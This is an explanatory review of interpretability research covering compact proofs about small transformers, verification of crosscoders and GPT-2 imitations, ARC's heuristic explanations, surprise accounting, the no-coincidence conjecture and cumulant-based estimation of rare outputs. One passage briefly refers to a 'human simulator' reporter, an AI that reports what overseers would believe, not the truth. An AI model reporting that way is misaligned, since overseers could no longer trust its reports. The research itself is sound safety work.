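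They worked out how one network did the task, then confirmed that the others worked the same way. The attention head gives larger numbers more weight, multiplying the weight by about 3.4 for each increase of one. It then copies the numbers into the output in proportion to their weights, so the network usually outputs the largest. The order of the numbers makes almost no difference.

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ sequences, about 16.8 million, and takes around 140 trillion operations.

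A much shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes an average. Suppose the sequence is 50, 12, 33, 20. The 12 and the 33 might both pull the output away from 50, but a mixture of them can't pull it further than the worse of the two could alone. The program therefore only checks simplified sequences, which contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other. If the network is right on all the simplified versions of a sequence, it must be right on the sequence itself.

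The number of cases now grows with the cube of the range of numbers instead of its fourth power, so Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof. For each case, the program assumes the least favourable order. This weakens the guarantee only a little, because order hardly affects these networks' outputs. The proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and still guarantees 95.3% accuracy on average.

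Even shorter proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers. The program groups together all the numbers well below the largest and assumes each is as harmful as the worst one in the group. If another number is too close to the largest, the program counts the sequence as wrong, which happened for about 6.9% of the sequences in one network.

The program can also simplify the table of attention scores, which has a row for each of the 64 possible values of the last number and a column for each of the 64 possible values of the number receiving attention. The rows are nearly identical, and the scores rise steadily from left to right. Multiplying one column of 64 numbers by one row of 64 numbers therefore reproduces the table almost exactly. The program can use these 128 numbers instead of the original 4,096, as long as it bounds the error.

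| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Group the smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention table | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Also use a cheaper limit on the table's error | 2 million | 31.6% |

Simplifying the table takes slightly more operations in networks this small, but the work on attention then grows more slowly as the range of numbers increases.

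The shorter proofs also depend on how they combine bounds on separate parts of the network. Suppose one part adds 10 to a score when the largest number is high and 0 when it is low, while another part adds 0 and 10 in the same cases. The total is always 10. A program that takes the minimum of each part separately gets 0 + 0 = 0, because it combines two cases that can't occur together. Gross and colleagues reduced this loss by moving the predictable part of one quantity into the other before taking the minimums. Without this step, the 70.2% guarantee in the table falls to 34.9%.

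The advantage over brute force grows with sequence length. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The cubic proof ran in under two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on average.

### Whether shorter proofs contain more understanding

Gross and colleagues compared proof length with understanding by counting how many numbers each proof leaves unexplained. If a proof treats part of the network as a black box that gives two numbers for each of 64 inputs, that part adds 128 to the count. Brute force leaves about a billion numbers unexplained, because the network gives 64 output scores for each of the 16.8 million sequences. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000, and the shorter proofs leave roughly 4,000 to 8,000.

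Shorter proofs therefore tended to leave less unexplained. But this is weak evidence, because a proof with more black boxes has more to check, and that alone usually makes it longer.

Comparing networks gives better evidence. Gross and colleagues applied the same kind of proof to all 151 networks, and the bounds tended to be tighter for networks that the simplified attention table described more accurately. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, the table's accuracy accounted for about 41% of the variation in tightness. A more accurate explanation can therefore tighten the bound without lengthening the proof.

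The researchers also looked at individual proofs. They couldn't find a way to check the copying step with little computation, and they didn't fully understand how the weights carry it out. In another part of the network, they could replace a table with its average row and weaken the guarantee only slightly, so they concluded that the last number barely affected that part. However, they say that none of the proofs led to qualitatively new insights.

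Across all the proofs, those that used more understanding had looser bounds. They were also shorter, so they left out more detail, some of which affects the network's answers. Proofs should therefore be compared with others of similar length, and the looser bounds don't contradict the comparison across networks.

### Why bounds loosen

The simplified attention table shows how a small error can ruin a proof. The network computes the table by multiplying four matrices (grids of numbers). After Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each matrix, the remainders looked like noise. They then compared ways to prove a limit on how much the product of these remainders could change the difference between two attention scores.

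| Method, for one network | Limit on the error |
|---|---|
| Multiply the remainders and measure the error directly | 1.85 |
| Multiply them, then use the most the product can stretch any vector | 10.7 |
| Use the most each remainder can stretch any vector | 43 |
| Use the overall size of each remainder | 2,732 |

In the same units, increasing a number by one raises its attention score by about 7. The real error is therefore too small to make the network give more attention to the smaller of two numbers. With a limit of 43, the proof can't rule out this mistake even for numbers six apart. A limit of 2,732 is larger than the difference in score between 0 and 63.

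The methods that use less computation have to allow for the worst possible combination of errors, in which each matrix turns the previous one's error in exactly the direction that the next one magnifies most. In the real network, the errors largely cancel, but confirming this would require the multiplication that these methods are meant to avoid. Gross and colleagues found a better method that gave a limit of 5.67, but a version of it that used even less computation gave 97.

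Gross and colleagues also filled the four matrices with random numbers of similar sizes, which gave an error of about 1.31. The real error of 1.85 was well outside the usual range for random numbers, so the remainders aren't pure noise. They suspect that training left larger errors uncorrected for large numbers, because the largest number in a sequence tends to exceed the others by more when it is high.

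ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that this problem affects proofs about neural networks in general. A proof has to allow for every way that parts of a network could interact, including ways that are incidental to the behaviour. For example, suppose a curve-detecting neuron in an image network passes its result to another curve detector in a later layer. A proof of what the later neuron will do has to rule out a third neuron that cancels the signal from the first.

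It is hard to prove that something has no hidden structure. About one in ten of the known digits of π is a 0, as we would expect if the digits followed no pattern, but nobody has proved that this proportion holds in the long run. Checking more digits doesn't settle the question, because a proof would have to exclude every pattern that could make zeros more or less common later. A proof about a network may also have to show that thousands of small errors never combine into a large one, even if there is no reason why they would.

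### Learned features and larger models

The max-of-four proofs required people to study the network and write a proof strategy by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes automating this with a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the first network's activity at many layers using a shared set of features. In principle, one procedure could turn any crosscoder into a proof about the network it describes.

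The proof works through the layers in order and limits the difference between the real activity and the crosscoder's description:

error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error from that layer,

where K is the most the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 3 and every layer adds 0.1, the limit is 0.1 after one layer, 0.4 after two, 1.3 after three and 4 after four. With current crosscoders, the limits are too loose to guarantee anything about a full model, but they are informative within a single layer.

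Some of the new error arises because the proof keeps only the strongest feature affecting each neuron and treats the others as error. In experiments on a 33-million-parameter model that writes short stories, the strongest feature accounted for an average of 30% of the features' total effect on a neuron. Penalising the other features during training raised this to 60% and barely worsened the crosscoder's description of the model. Stronger penalties made the description noticeably worse.

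Researchers often explain a language model by training a more readable network to imitate one of its layers, which introduces a related kind of error. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) use a verification program to prove a limit on how far the imitation can differ from the layer when someone replaces words in a sentence with synonyms. They also search for inputs that make the difference large.

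Using both proof and search helps show whether a loose limit comes from a weak proof or a poor explanation. In GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, the proven limits became looser in later layers. The search also found larger real differences there, so the explanations themselves had become less accurate.

Including the limit in the training of one imitation for GPT-2 reduced the limit by about 90%. Even then, the proof could guarantee only that two or three of the 20 most active features would stay in the top 20 after a change in wording. GPT-2's own sensitivity to wording may be part of the reason, because replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-word prediction 21% of the time. Ladner and Althoff had to check each layer separately because current verification programs can't handle the full model.

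*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies verification to image models. Its algorithms search for a small part of the network that provably gives the same results as the whole network for every input in a given region. Neither project uses proof length to score an explanation, but both replace tests on sample inputs with guarantees.

Two projects from 2024 stayed closer to the original method. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that add two numbers and subtract 59 if the total is 59 or more, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. These networks have a layer of 512 neurons, of a kind the max-of-four networks lack. Earlier researchers had described what this layer does by running it on every input.

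Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, with one neuron for each rectangle. This let them prove a limit on the error for all inputs at once, using a calculation whose length grows only in proportion to the number of neurons and the range of numbers. In the network they studied most closely, the proven limit was between 48% and 70% of the correct value, depending on the frequency of the curve, while the real error was 3% to 5%. Some rectangles overlap and others leave gaps, so their errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues had no short proof of how much.

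In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used proofs to compare competing explanations. Their networks were given two rearrangements of five objects and learned to find the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Earlier teams had given two explanations of how such networks work, and Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful guarantee from either.

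Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, and the check ran three times as fast as brute force. The earlier explanations yielded no guarantee, which suggests that they were incomplete, though someone else might find a better way to turn them into proofs. The threefold saving is small compared with the factor of four million for the cubic proof.

### Whether proofs can scale

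Gross and colleagues say it is an open question whether proofs will work for larger models. They argue that much of the difficulty lies in understanding the models, and that a loose bound is useful because it reveals a gap in that understanding. On this view, proof length and tightness can help researchers compare explanations even if nobody ever proves that a large model is safe. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) also recommends using the method to score explanations for accuracy and simplicity.

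*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, gives some support to their argument. It finds that explanations of large models are often incomplete and take much more work as models grow. Most methods for tracing a model's computation explain only one token at a time. These problems would remain even if researchers gave up on proofs.

But a loose bound doesn't always mean that there is more to understand. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why small errors don't build up. If so, even a complete account of a network's mechanism could score poorly. They suggest that future work might estimate what typically happens instead of guarding against the worst case. ARC prefers this approach and considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks. Its estimates of the max-of-four networks' accuracy were much closer to the true values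 than the proven bounds were.

The case for proofs may be stronger if AI systems start to produce explanations faster than people can check them. Gross, in *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, argues that formal proofs would let people trust such a system's results, because they could check the proof without trusting the system that found it. Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024) points out that a numerical score would also give the system something to optimise. Automation would remove the need to write proofs by hand, but it wouldn't produce short proofs where none exist. Gross lists unstructured noise as the main remaining obstacle.

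## Counting what an explanation leaves surprising

A proof about a network has to rule out hidden structure. ARC instead proposes assuming that there is none beyond what someone has pointed out, and making a best guess on that basis. ARC calls this a heuristic explanation. Unlike a proof, it can be revised if someone later points out more structure.

### Unrelated until shown otherwise

The main rule, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu set out in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), is to treat two quantities as unrelated until there is a reason not to. If we know only how likely events A and B are separately, we estimate

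P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B).

For example, about 1 in 14 numbers near a million is prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are unrelated, both should be true for about 1 in 190 of these numbers. We might then notice that a large prime x is odd, so x + 2 is also odd and therefore twice as likely to be prime. Other corrections lower the estimate, but all the known corrections together raise it by about 30%.

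Sometimes a correction overturns the estimate. By the same reasoning, x and x + 1 should both be prime about 1 time in 190, until we notice that one of them is always even. A less obvious case is the equation a³ + b³ = c³. If cubes were scattered at random, we would expect a few solutions in positive whole numbers. There are none, because every large solution would have to come from a smaller one by a certain formula, and there are no small ones to start from.

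A heuristic estimator would be a program that makes such estimates. It would take a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it, and return a best guess. ARC's *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) gives the example of estimating the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point of √101, √102, and so on up to √120. With no arguments, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. Calculating √101 shows that its sixth digit is 5, which changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. The sixth digit of √102 is 4, so the next estimate is 5 + 4 + 18 × 4.5 = 90.

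ARC also wants an estimator to be unable to predict its own errors. After the calculation of √101, the next digit could move the estimate to anything from 86 to 95. These possibilities average 90.5, which is the current estimate. If they averaged more, the estimate should already have been higher. ARC has tried several ways to make this requirement precise but hasn't found a satisfactory one.

Christiano and colleagues list other properties an estimator should have. For example, estimating two quantities separately and adding the results should give the same answer as estimating their sum directly, and hearing the same argument twice should make no difference. They know of no estimator with all the listed properties.

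A valid argument could make even a good estimator less accurate. Suppose three unknown numbers are each +1 or −1, and the estimator puts their sum at 0. A proof that one of them is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If the other two are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2. Someone who chose which arguments to present could therefore push an estimate away from the truth without saying anything false.

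### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

Researchers also need a way to tell how much a heuristic explanation explains. ARC's method, surprise accounting, uses the formula

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

Surprise is the negative base-2 logarithm of a probability, so an event with a probability of 1/8 has a surprise of 3 bits. The surprise of the explanation counts everything in it that just happens to be so. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the behaviour still seems to someone who knows the explanation. These two quantities correspond to the length and tightness of a proof, but both are in bits, so researchers can add them.

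*Formalizing the presumption of independence* gave an earlier version of this measure, which was just the length of the argument, as if every step were a surprise. Christiano and colleagues thought this too crude, but it showed why checking every case explains so little. Each case works out for no apparent reason, so the list of checks is as surprising as the original fact.

ARC's worked example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both of its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is, and a NOT gate swaps TRUE and FALSE. The circuit has a top half and a bottom half, which both receive the same eight inputs. Each half has seven AND and OR gates in layers of four, two and one, with NOT gates on some of the connections. A final gate combines the outputs of the two halves. The circuit outputs TRUE whatever the inputs are, even though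 the arrangement of its gates looks random.

| Explanation | Bits for the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates do too | 23 | 0 | 23 |

There are 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, each TRUE carries 1 bit of surprise, the same as a coin landing heads.

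Saying that the last gate is an OR takes 1 bit, because it could equally well have been an AND. If the two halves behave like independent coin flips, the gate outputs TRUE three quarters of the time. The 256 outputs then have a surprise of 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106.25 bits.

Each connection in the top half has a partner in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one connection in each pair has a NOT gate. In later layers, either both have one or neither does. There are 15 pairs, counting the two connections to the last gate as a pair, and each could have followed the opposite rule, so the pattern adds 15 bits.

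The paired signals that enter the first layer are therefore always opposite, so their correlation is −1. If they enter an AND gate and an OR gate, the outputs are opposite too. If both gates are of the same type, the outputs are unrelated on average. Nobody has pointed out a pattern in these gates yet, so both cases are equally likely and the correlation halves at each layer, reaching −0.125 at the last gate. This makes it slightly less likely that both halves are FALSE, and raises the chance of TRUE from 75% to 78.125%. The 256 outputs now have a surprise of 91.17 bits. The addition makes the explanation 15 bits longer and reduces the surprise by just over 15 bits.

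**The AND and OR gates.** Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. There are seven pairs, so this adds 7 bits. "Not (a and b)" equals "(not a) or (not b)", and applying this rule layer by layer shows that the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. One half is therefore always TRUE, so the last gate always outputs TRUE and no surprise remains.

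The two patterns depend on each other. Pointing out the AND and OR pattern without the NOT pattern would add 7 bits to the explanation and save nothing, because the halves would still seem as likely to agree as to disagree.

ARC believes that 23 bits is the minimum because of how the circuit was made. Its designer chose the top half at random, made the bottom half by copying and negating the top, and joined the halves with an OR. The last two steps fixed 23 choices with two options each: seven gates and 14 connections in the bottom half, the last gate, and how the two halves connect to it. A random circuit would therefore follow the pattern about once in 8 million times. When an explanation's total surprise equals the amount of selection that produced the behaviour, there is no reason to expect a better one, and only an accidental pattern in the design could lower the total.

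The saving grows quickly with the size of the circuit. With 16 inputs and the same design, the full explanation would take 47 bits, compared with 65,536 bits for no explanation.

Nobody can try every input to a large network, so researchers would have to explain its behaviour on a sample. If someone had tried only 40 of the circuit's inputs, the OR explanation would have a total of about 17.6 bits, which is lower than the full explanation's total. With 54 or more inputs, the full explanation has the lower total, and it also predicts the output for every untried input.

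In this example the best explanation is also a proof, but that won't always be the case. For a circuit that computes a cryptographic hash, ARC expects that nobody could do better than treating the output as random.

### How this differs from description length

Statisticians already choose models by adding two similar quantities. The minimum description length principle picks the model that needs the fewest bits for the model itself plus the data written with the model's help. The Bayesian information criterion is a related formula. In bits, and divided by two, it is

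(k / 2) × log₂ n − log₂(probability of the data under the model),

where k is the number of adjustable parameters and n is the number of observations. ARC describes the total surprise as very similar to this criterion.

When a reader asked how surprise accounting differed from minimum description length, ARC replied that the two share a basic idea but solve different problems. Minimum description length is used to select a model for some data. In the circuit example, the data might be the 256 inputs, each paired with TRUE. The best model would then be a much simpler circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. Surprise accounting keeps the original circuit, because its purpose is to explain why that circuit behaves as it does.

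This difference matters for the reporters in the diamond vault example. If the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in training, their answers have the same shortest description. But an explanation of each reporter has to start from its weights, so the two explanations can leave different amounts of surprise.

### When a table is explanation enough

Surprise accounting also determines when a lookup table counts as an explanation. Suppose a network has learned where 1,000 people live, each in one of 16 cities. A table listing every person's city takes 4 bits per person, or 4,000 bits. If everyone whose name starts with the same letter lives in the same city, a rule with 26 entries takes only 104 bits, so the full table is a poor explanation. If the cities are random, no explanation has a lower total than the table, and ARC would accept it.

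Much of the best explanation of a language model might consist of such entries. A commenter on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, a later ARC post, asked whether a compressed table of the training data could explain a model's low loss. ARC replied that its explanations would probably include facts about the data, such as that "Obama" usually follows "Barack". The commenter doubted that this would help much with safety, because good predictions depend mostly on knowledge, and an explanation made up of facts wouldn't show whether the model was dangerous.

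An explanation of limited size also has to leave out some of the model's behaviour. The forum post *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* argues that choosing which parts to include is crucial for explaining anything interesting, and that nobody knows how to do it.

### Estimating the accuracy of a real network

In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Gabriel Wu (2024) wrote a heuristic explanation for a small transformer that finds the largest of ten different numbers between 1 and 64. The network has one layer and one attention head, like the networks for which Gross and colleagues proved bounds. It has about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ possible inputs, far too many to check.

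Wu's program goes through each possible largest number in turn. It calculates which attention scores are likely, then how much attention the largest number and the others receive. From this it estimates the network's output scores, and finally the average probability the network gives to the right answer. At each stage, the program represents a range of likely values by ten numbers, which are the averages of the lowest tenth, the next tenth and so on.

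The attention scores are exact apart from this rounding, but the later stages assume independence. For example, a number's size affects both how much attention it receives and what it adds to the output, but Wu treats the two as unrelated.

Wu's program took about three seconds to estimate that the network gives the right answer an average probability of 0.99992. The actual average is 0.99990. The cubic proof's guarantee was looser, averaging more than four percentage points below the true accuracy of the max-of-four networks. These results aren't strictly comparable, because the networks differ and Wu measured the probability of the right answer instead of how often the network chose it.

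But an estimate, unlike a proven bound, can be too high. Wu added random noise to the weights of 100 copies of the network, and his estimates for these copies were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. Overestimating is the more dangerous error for anyone relying on the estimate for safety. Using more than ten numbers for each range lowered the estimates.

Wu didn't calculate the total surprise of his explanation. He says it should be no greater than the amount of selection that could have produced the network, which he puts at roughly the number of parameters, or about 8,500 here. He strongly suspects that the total is above this limit, and he doesn't know whether anyone could reduce it enough. So an accurate estimate can still be a poor explanation by this measure.

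### Which other circuits were possible

The number of bits depends on what else the circuit could have been. ARC's example implicitly compares it with circuits in which each gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR, and each connection has a NOT gate with probability one half. ARC calls such a collection a reference class.

Suppose 90% of the gates in the class were ORs instead. An AND gate would face an OR gate in only 18% of pairs, so pointing out each of the seven pairs would take about 2.5 bits instead of 1, and the full explanation would take about 32.5 bits. Or suppose one circuit in ten came from a designer who always copied and negated the top half. The full explanation would then take only 3.3 bits, because pointing out that this circuit came from that designer would explain everything else.

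Choosing a reference class is the earlier problem of choosing a language for reasons, in a different form. ARC wants to allow explanations that use several reference classes, and even ones that don't correspond to any precise probabilities. It says the arbitrary choice of class is an obstacle to making surprise accounting precise, and that this "core issue remains unresolved". For now, the circuit's 23 bits are exact only because ARC chose both the circuit and the class.

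### Whether every coincidence has a reason

Looking for explanations with low surprise makes sense only if they exist. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, for instance, we would expect someone to be able to explain why, even if they couldn't prove it.

Some evidence supports this no-coincidence principle. In 1853, Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes divided by 4 leave a remainder of 3 slightly more often than 1. Mathematicians have since found a reason. Primes and powers of primes, taken together, should split evenly between the two remainders. The square of an odd prime always leaves 1, so the primes themselves must leave 3 more often. All known proofs of the bias depend on unproven conjectures, but this argument makes the bias unsurprising.

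Christiano and colleagues also sampled Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory. They estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking this figure too seriously because nobody has defined what a valid heuristic argument is.

Some unlikely facts clearly have no reason. Any particular record of 100 coin flips had a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, but it takes 100 bits to write down. The principle therefore has to allow for the length of the statement. There are about 1,000 statements of 10 bits, and if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck. A coincidence needs a reason only if its probability is much less than one divided by the number of statements of that length.

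The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns the idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs. Each circuit maps 3n bits to 3n bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. In a circuit that behaved randomly, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would expect about 1,000 such cases, and the chance of having none would be around 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. But a circuit that flips every bit has none, because the zeros all become ones.

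The conjecture is that a fast program could check explanations of this coincidence. The program would receive a circuit and a piece of advice, and either accept or reject them. For every circuit with the coincidence, some reasonably short advice would make the program accept. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice would. ("Fast" and "reasonably short" mean that the running time and the length of the advice grow no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size.)

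The program can sometimes accept a circuit that lacks the coincidence. If a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the rest, it has the coincidence with a probability of about 37%. The program must accept the circuits of this kind that have the coincidence, and may be unable to distinguish them from those that don't.

An earlier version of the conjecture was about circuits that output TRUE for every input, like the one in the worked example. That version failed because many kinds of random circuit do this anyway. A program could also have accepted any circuit that output TRUE on a few random inputs, without needing a reason. As far as ARC knows, its later version avoids both problems.

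A commenter on *A computational no-coincidence principle* objected that some true statements have only astronomically long proofs, and that some of these would surely look like outrageous coincidences. ARC answered that a reason needn't be a proof. The commenter replied that any system of heuristic arguments would have similar gaps, and that most mathematical facts are true for no further reason. For example, there may be no further reason why a particular program runs for thousands of steps without stopping. ARC agrees that such facts exist, but argues that they aren't unlikely enough to count as outrageous coincidences. The two sides therefore disagree about whether far more unlikely facts can also be true without a reason.

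ARC's evidence comes from small circuits. When it looked at random ones with the coincidence, the cause was obvious from their structure. This may not hold for larger circuits, and ARC says that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

A proof either way looks unlikely. If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which means roughly that every puzzle without a solution has a short proof that it has none. Most experts doubt this, and so does ARC. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture would also hold with any percentage below 100 for circuits that lack the coincidence. Its author leans towards thinking the conjecture is false, but notes that disproving it would settle whether P equals NP. ARC expects that the standard axioms of mathematics can't prove the conjecture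 even if it is true, because they can't rule out that some circuit has the coincidence by chance.

Even if the conjecture is true, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) might not get what it wants, because the advice might work without describing any structure we would call a reason. If the conjecture is false, ARC says it may lose confidence that neural networks have explanations in its sense. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) adopts the more concrete goal of understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling allows.

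## Judging explanations by whether they beat sampling

In ARC's newer test, an explanation of a network has to help someone estimate a fact about the network's outputs, such as how often it gives a wrong answer. The usual way to estimate this is to run the network on random inputs and average the results. An explanation passes if it yields an estimate at least as accurate as that average for the same amount of computation.

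As with proof length, we count the computation used to make the estimate, not to run the network. If one run takes a million steps, an estimate that competes with 1,000 runs can use up to a billion steps. If the network takes ten times as long to run, the estimate can use ten times as many steps, so the test doesn't penalise slow networks.

### The error of a sample average

If a network's output has variance σ², the average of n independent runs has

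mean squared error = σ² / n.

For a rare event, let the output be 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise. If its probability is p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is almost exactly p. The typical error after n runs is then √(p/n), or 1/√(np) as a fraction of p. When p is 10⁻⁶, a relative error of 10% requires np = 100, so it takes 10⁸ runs. With far fewer than 1/p runs, the event will probably never occur, so the estimate will be zero.

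Knowing a network's structure can make most of this work unnecessary. ARC gives the example of a detector that flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Suppose each holds for one input in a million, and an analysis of the network shows that they are independent. All three then hold with probability 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling would take roughly 10¹⁸ runs, but about three million are enough to roughly estimate the three separate probabilities. ARC hopes to train models against estimates like this, so that training could make a disaster less likely even if nobody had ever seen it happen.

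### What counts as mechanistic

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also requires the estimate to be mechanistic, which means that it follows from the network's structure and does not depend on assuming that untried inputs resemble the tried ones. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates the idea with a problem from number theory. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the problem is to estimate the average score.

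Suppose someone checks 1,000 random numbers out of 2³⁰, scoring each +1 if it has an even number of factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If 520 are even and 480 are odd, sampling estimates the average score as 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimate might start by assuming that the two scores are equally common and that one number's score is unrelated to another's. The expected total for the unchecked numbers is then still zero, so the estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. A mechanistic estimate can use randomly chosen numbers as long as it doesn't treat them as representative of the rest.

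This rule can make an estimate much worse. If a network outputs 1 on every input, sampling gives the right answer after a single run, while a mechanistic estimate that starts from 0 has hardly changed after 100 runs. Relying on the no-coincidence principle, ARC expects that such a consistent pattern has a reason, which someone can supply as an explanation.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC calls the general form of this belief the matching sampling principle. It conjectures that every network design has a mechanistic estimation program, and that every setting of the weights has an explanation that makes the program work. The explanation can be at most a constant number of times longer than the list of weights. For any n, the program must satisfy

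estimation time ≤ constant × n × time of one run,

mean squared error ≤ σ² / n.

In this form, the explanation could contain the answer. ARC therefore splits the network's input into two parts, c and x. The program receives a random c and has to estimate the average output over all x. Its error, averaged over c, must be competitive with that of sampling. If c has 100 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ averages, far too many for the explanation to list.

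ARC supports the conjecture with a circuit that has 100 inputs. A simple calculation suggests that it outputs TRUE half the time, but the real figure is 49%. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. The cause might be that several gates share inputs. In that case, the explanation can include the resulting correlations, and the program can use them to correct its estimate without running the circuit.

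Alternatively, the output might depend only on the first ten inputs and happen to be TRUE for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Nobody can explain that percentage further. But given the explanation that the other 90 inputs don't matter, the program can check all 1,024 combinations, which takes about a tenth as many runs as sampling.

The principle leaves open how to find the explanation. In another version, a second program tracks training and builds the explanation as it goes, using about as much computation as training does. *A Mike's-Eye View* gives a reason for tracking training. Most cryptographers believe someone could scramble a program so well that its code would reveal nothing useful beyond its outputs. If someone scrambled a network this way, its finished weights alone might not be enough to find the explanation.

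### Passing a summary through the layers

ARC's main estimation method is cumulant propagation, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2022. It calculates how the values at each layer are distributed, without running the network on any input. It represents each distribution by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from a normal distribution, whose higher cumulants are all zero.

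The calculation starts with the cumulants of the inputs. If the inputs are independent and standard normal, each has a variance of 1 and all other cumulants are zero. The next layer takes weighted sums of the inputs, and simple formulas give the cumulants of these sums exactly.

The layer then applies an activation function to each sum. A common one is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The method approximates the activation function with a polynomial and computes the new cumulants from the old ones, ignoring cumulants above a chosen order K. It repeats both steps for each layer and reads off the mean after the last layer.

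A tiny network shows how the approximation can go wrong. It takes one standard normal input x, computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and adds them to get z. Its output is ReLU(−z). Since z is |x|, it is never negative, so the output is always 0.

| What the summary includes | Estimated average output |
|---|---|
| Means and variances | 0.073 |
| Also the covariance of the first two neurons | 0.026 |
| Also the third-order cumulant of z | 0.004 |

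The first estimate treats the two neurons as unrelated, although one is always zero when the other is positive. The second corrects this but treats z as normally distributed, which gives z about a 9% chance of being negative. The third accounts for z's longer right tail.

The approximation works better in wide networks with random weights. Each sum in these networks has many small contributions, so it is close to normal, and the covariances between different neurons shrink as the width grows. A neuron's own variance doesn't shrink, so ignoring terms in which the same neuron appears repeatedly causes an error that remains at any width. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate these terms separately in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. When they removed this correction and one other, the error no longer fell as the networks got wider.

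### Which networks the method covers

An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a neural network in which every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next. For random MLPs with a fixed number of layers, Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm needs less computation than sampling if the target error is small enough, and that the savings factor is proportional to the width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but their main experiments used ReLU.

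At a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling once they included fourth-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to (layers / width)ᴷ. For K = 3 and the same width, this rises from 1/262,144 with four layers to 1/512 with 32.

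The advantage was larger for rare events. They changed the last activation function so that the average output was the probability of a value above 3. With about as much computation as 5,695 runs, their algorithm had a relative error below 30% for probabilities near two in a million. By the earlier formula, sampling would need about six million runs to match that error.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says the algorithms often take longer than sampling on a real computer, because nobody has seriously tried to optimise them for the hardware.

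The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also matched sampling on some problems that don't involve a neural network. One is finding the probability that a random vector lies on the chosen side of each of many random planes. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers this problem along with random logic puzzles and a quantity called the permanent of a random matrix. Each problem involves finding the average of a product of random functions.

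Trained networks are harder, because training can create patterns that low-order cumulants miss. Suppose nine values are each +1 or −1 at random, and a tenth is their product. Any nine of the ten are independent, so no cumulant that combines fewer than ten of them shows the connection. But the chance that all ten are +1 is 1 in 512, twice what it would be if all ten were independent. ARC wants the explanation to specify which higher-order cumulants to include, and wants this choice updated after each step of training.

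In 2025, ARC reported progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained output layer, but it hadn't finished an algorithm for them. Wu and colleagues also trained a small network to imitate a random one by reducing the estimated difference between them. This was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the method has good guarantees only for random weights.

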